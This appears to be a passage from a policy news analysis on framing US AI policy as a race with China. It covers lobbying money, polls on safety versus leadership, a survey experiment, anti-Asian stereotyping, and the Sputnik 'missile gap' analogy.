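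Companies that want to influence the government have plenty of money to do so. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman started a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and oppose policies that would help China pull ahead.

Profit is only part of the explanation. Some of the people most afraid of advanced AI also helped make competition with China the centre of American AI policy. Several people who helped design Biden's chip controls came from organisations concerned with catastrophic risks, and one of them, Jason Matheny, had worked at an Oxford institute that studied human extinction. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that tries to prevent such disasters, funded two of the research groups that shaped the policy. The foundation, now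 called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.

The companies disagree about policy, so their interests can't explain everything the government does. Nvidia loses sales when Washington restricts chip exports to China, and Anthropic faces stronger Chinese competitors without those restrictions, yet both can say they want America to win. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an "open secret" in Washington that you could get anything done by attaching the word China to it.

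### What voters think

Talk of a race seems to persuade officials more than voters. In a June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 43 per cent of Americans said it was extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI, while 22 per cent said it was not too important or not important at all. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important, by 54 per cent to 34 per cent.

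RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* is more favourable to the White House. Respondents rated the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10, and RAND concluded that their views broadly matched the official framing. ArcaMax, a news site, reports that 37 per cent of them called leadership "critical". But people who want their country to lead may not want it to give up safety.

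Polls that ask about the trade-off give different results. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 survey in which most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar preference, though a coalition of artists and entertainers who want limits on AI paid for that poll. An earlier poll in TIME found large majorities in both parties sceptical of racing without rules.

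The answers probably depend on the wording. "China might take the lead" sounds less alarming than "China might be able to defeat the United States in a war", and a pollster who used the second phrase would probably find less support for strict rules. In these polls, most voters choose safety when the stated downside sounds moderate. To learn whether the race framing changes voters' minds, researchers have to show it to some people and not to others.

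GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a 2018 survey experiment with 2,000 Americans. Some respondents read a nationalist case for leading in AI, some a warning that an arms race could lead to war, and some an appeal to common humanity. A control group read nothing. All of them then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work with China to avoid an arms race. The warning about war reduced support for more military investment by 27 per cent. The other messages, including the nationalist one, made little difference.

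The nationalist message may have failed because it was short, or because people had already heard it. The experiment also took place four years before ChatGPT, and its questions were about military spending, not regulation. It gives no reason to think hearing about the race turns voters against safety rules, but it suggests that hearing about the dangers of racing can change what they support.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed seven countries and found the strongest support for regulating AI in China, Britain and the United States. This may suggest that talk of a race is not turning the public against regulation, since one might otherwise expect lower support in the two countries said to be racing. The evidence is weak, because the countries differ in many other ways.

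### Old fears of Asia

In *Yellow Techno-Peril* (Big Data & Society, 2024), McInerney argues that American talk of an AI arms race draws on anti-Asian stereotypes. One is that China and the West are opposed civilisations, which makes cooperation seem hopeless. In 2023, for example, an American general contrasted his own "Judeo-Christian society", which he said had a moral compass, with societies that had different foundations. Another is the "Yellow Peril", an old Western fear of being overrun by Asian people, which returned in the 1980s as a fear of Japanese technology.

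These fears have hurt people who had nothing to do with any foreign government. In 1982 two men in Detroit beat Vincent Chin to death. They blamed Chin, a Chinese American draughtsman, for the effects of Japanese competition on the car industry. In 2018 the Justice Department began its China Initiative to catch economic spies. By the time the programme ended in 2022, it had come to include almost any case with a link to China, and 88 per cent of the people charged were of Chinese heritage.

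McInerney collected news stories by following terms such as "AI arms race" and read their language closely. This method can show that a stereotype is present, but not how common it is or whether it changed a policy. Criticism of the Communist Party also doesn't require hostility to Chinese people, who suffer most from its repression. But a politician who warns about "China" without saying whether he means its government, its companies or its people makes listeners more likely to confuse the two.

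Suspicion of Chinese people can also hurt America's chances of winning. Abiri cites an estimate that 47 per cent of the world's top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China. Many of them work in America. If they feel unwelcome and return to China, China gains their skills.

### The case for calling it a race

Supporters of the race framing say it describes a real rivalry. David Feith, a former American diplomat, argues in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that Trump's policy "rightly recognizes" that America must win. He expects AI to drive economic growth and military power, and fears that vast quantities of advanced American technology have already reached China through smuggling and loopholes in export controls.

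Chinese leaders use competitive language too. In 2018 Xi Jinping told senior officials to seize the high ground in core AI technologies, and in 2025 the computer scientist Gao Wen described AI in the party's main newspaper as a "strategic commanding height" in the competition between major powers. American politicians would not end this rivalry by refusing to mention it, but they could discuss it without implying that it has an end point or that the first country to reach it takes everything.

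A race can also persuade legislators to pay for things that a country should have anyway. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Congress paid for better teaching in science, mathematics and languages. Fear of falling behind China helped pass the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided about $52 billion for chip manufacturing and research. Factories built with that money reduce America's dependence on Taiwan. None of these investments requires anyone to release an unsafe AI system.

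But Sputnik also led Americans to believe in a "missile gap" that did not exist. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By 1961, American satellites had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, fewer than the United States, yet his administration still ordered about a thousand new ones. Americans may be making a similar mistake about AI. In Pew's June 2026 survey, people were three times as likely to think China was more advanced in AI as to think the United States was, although the best American models were months ahead.
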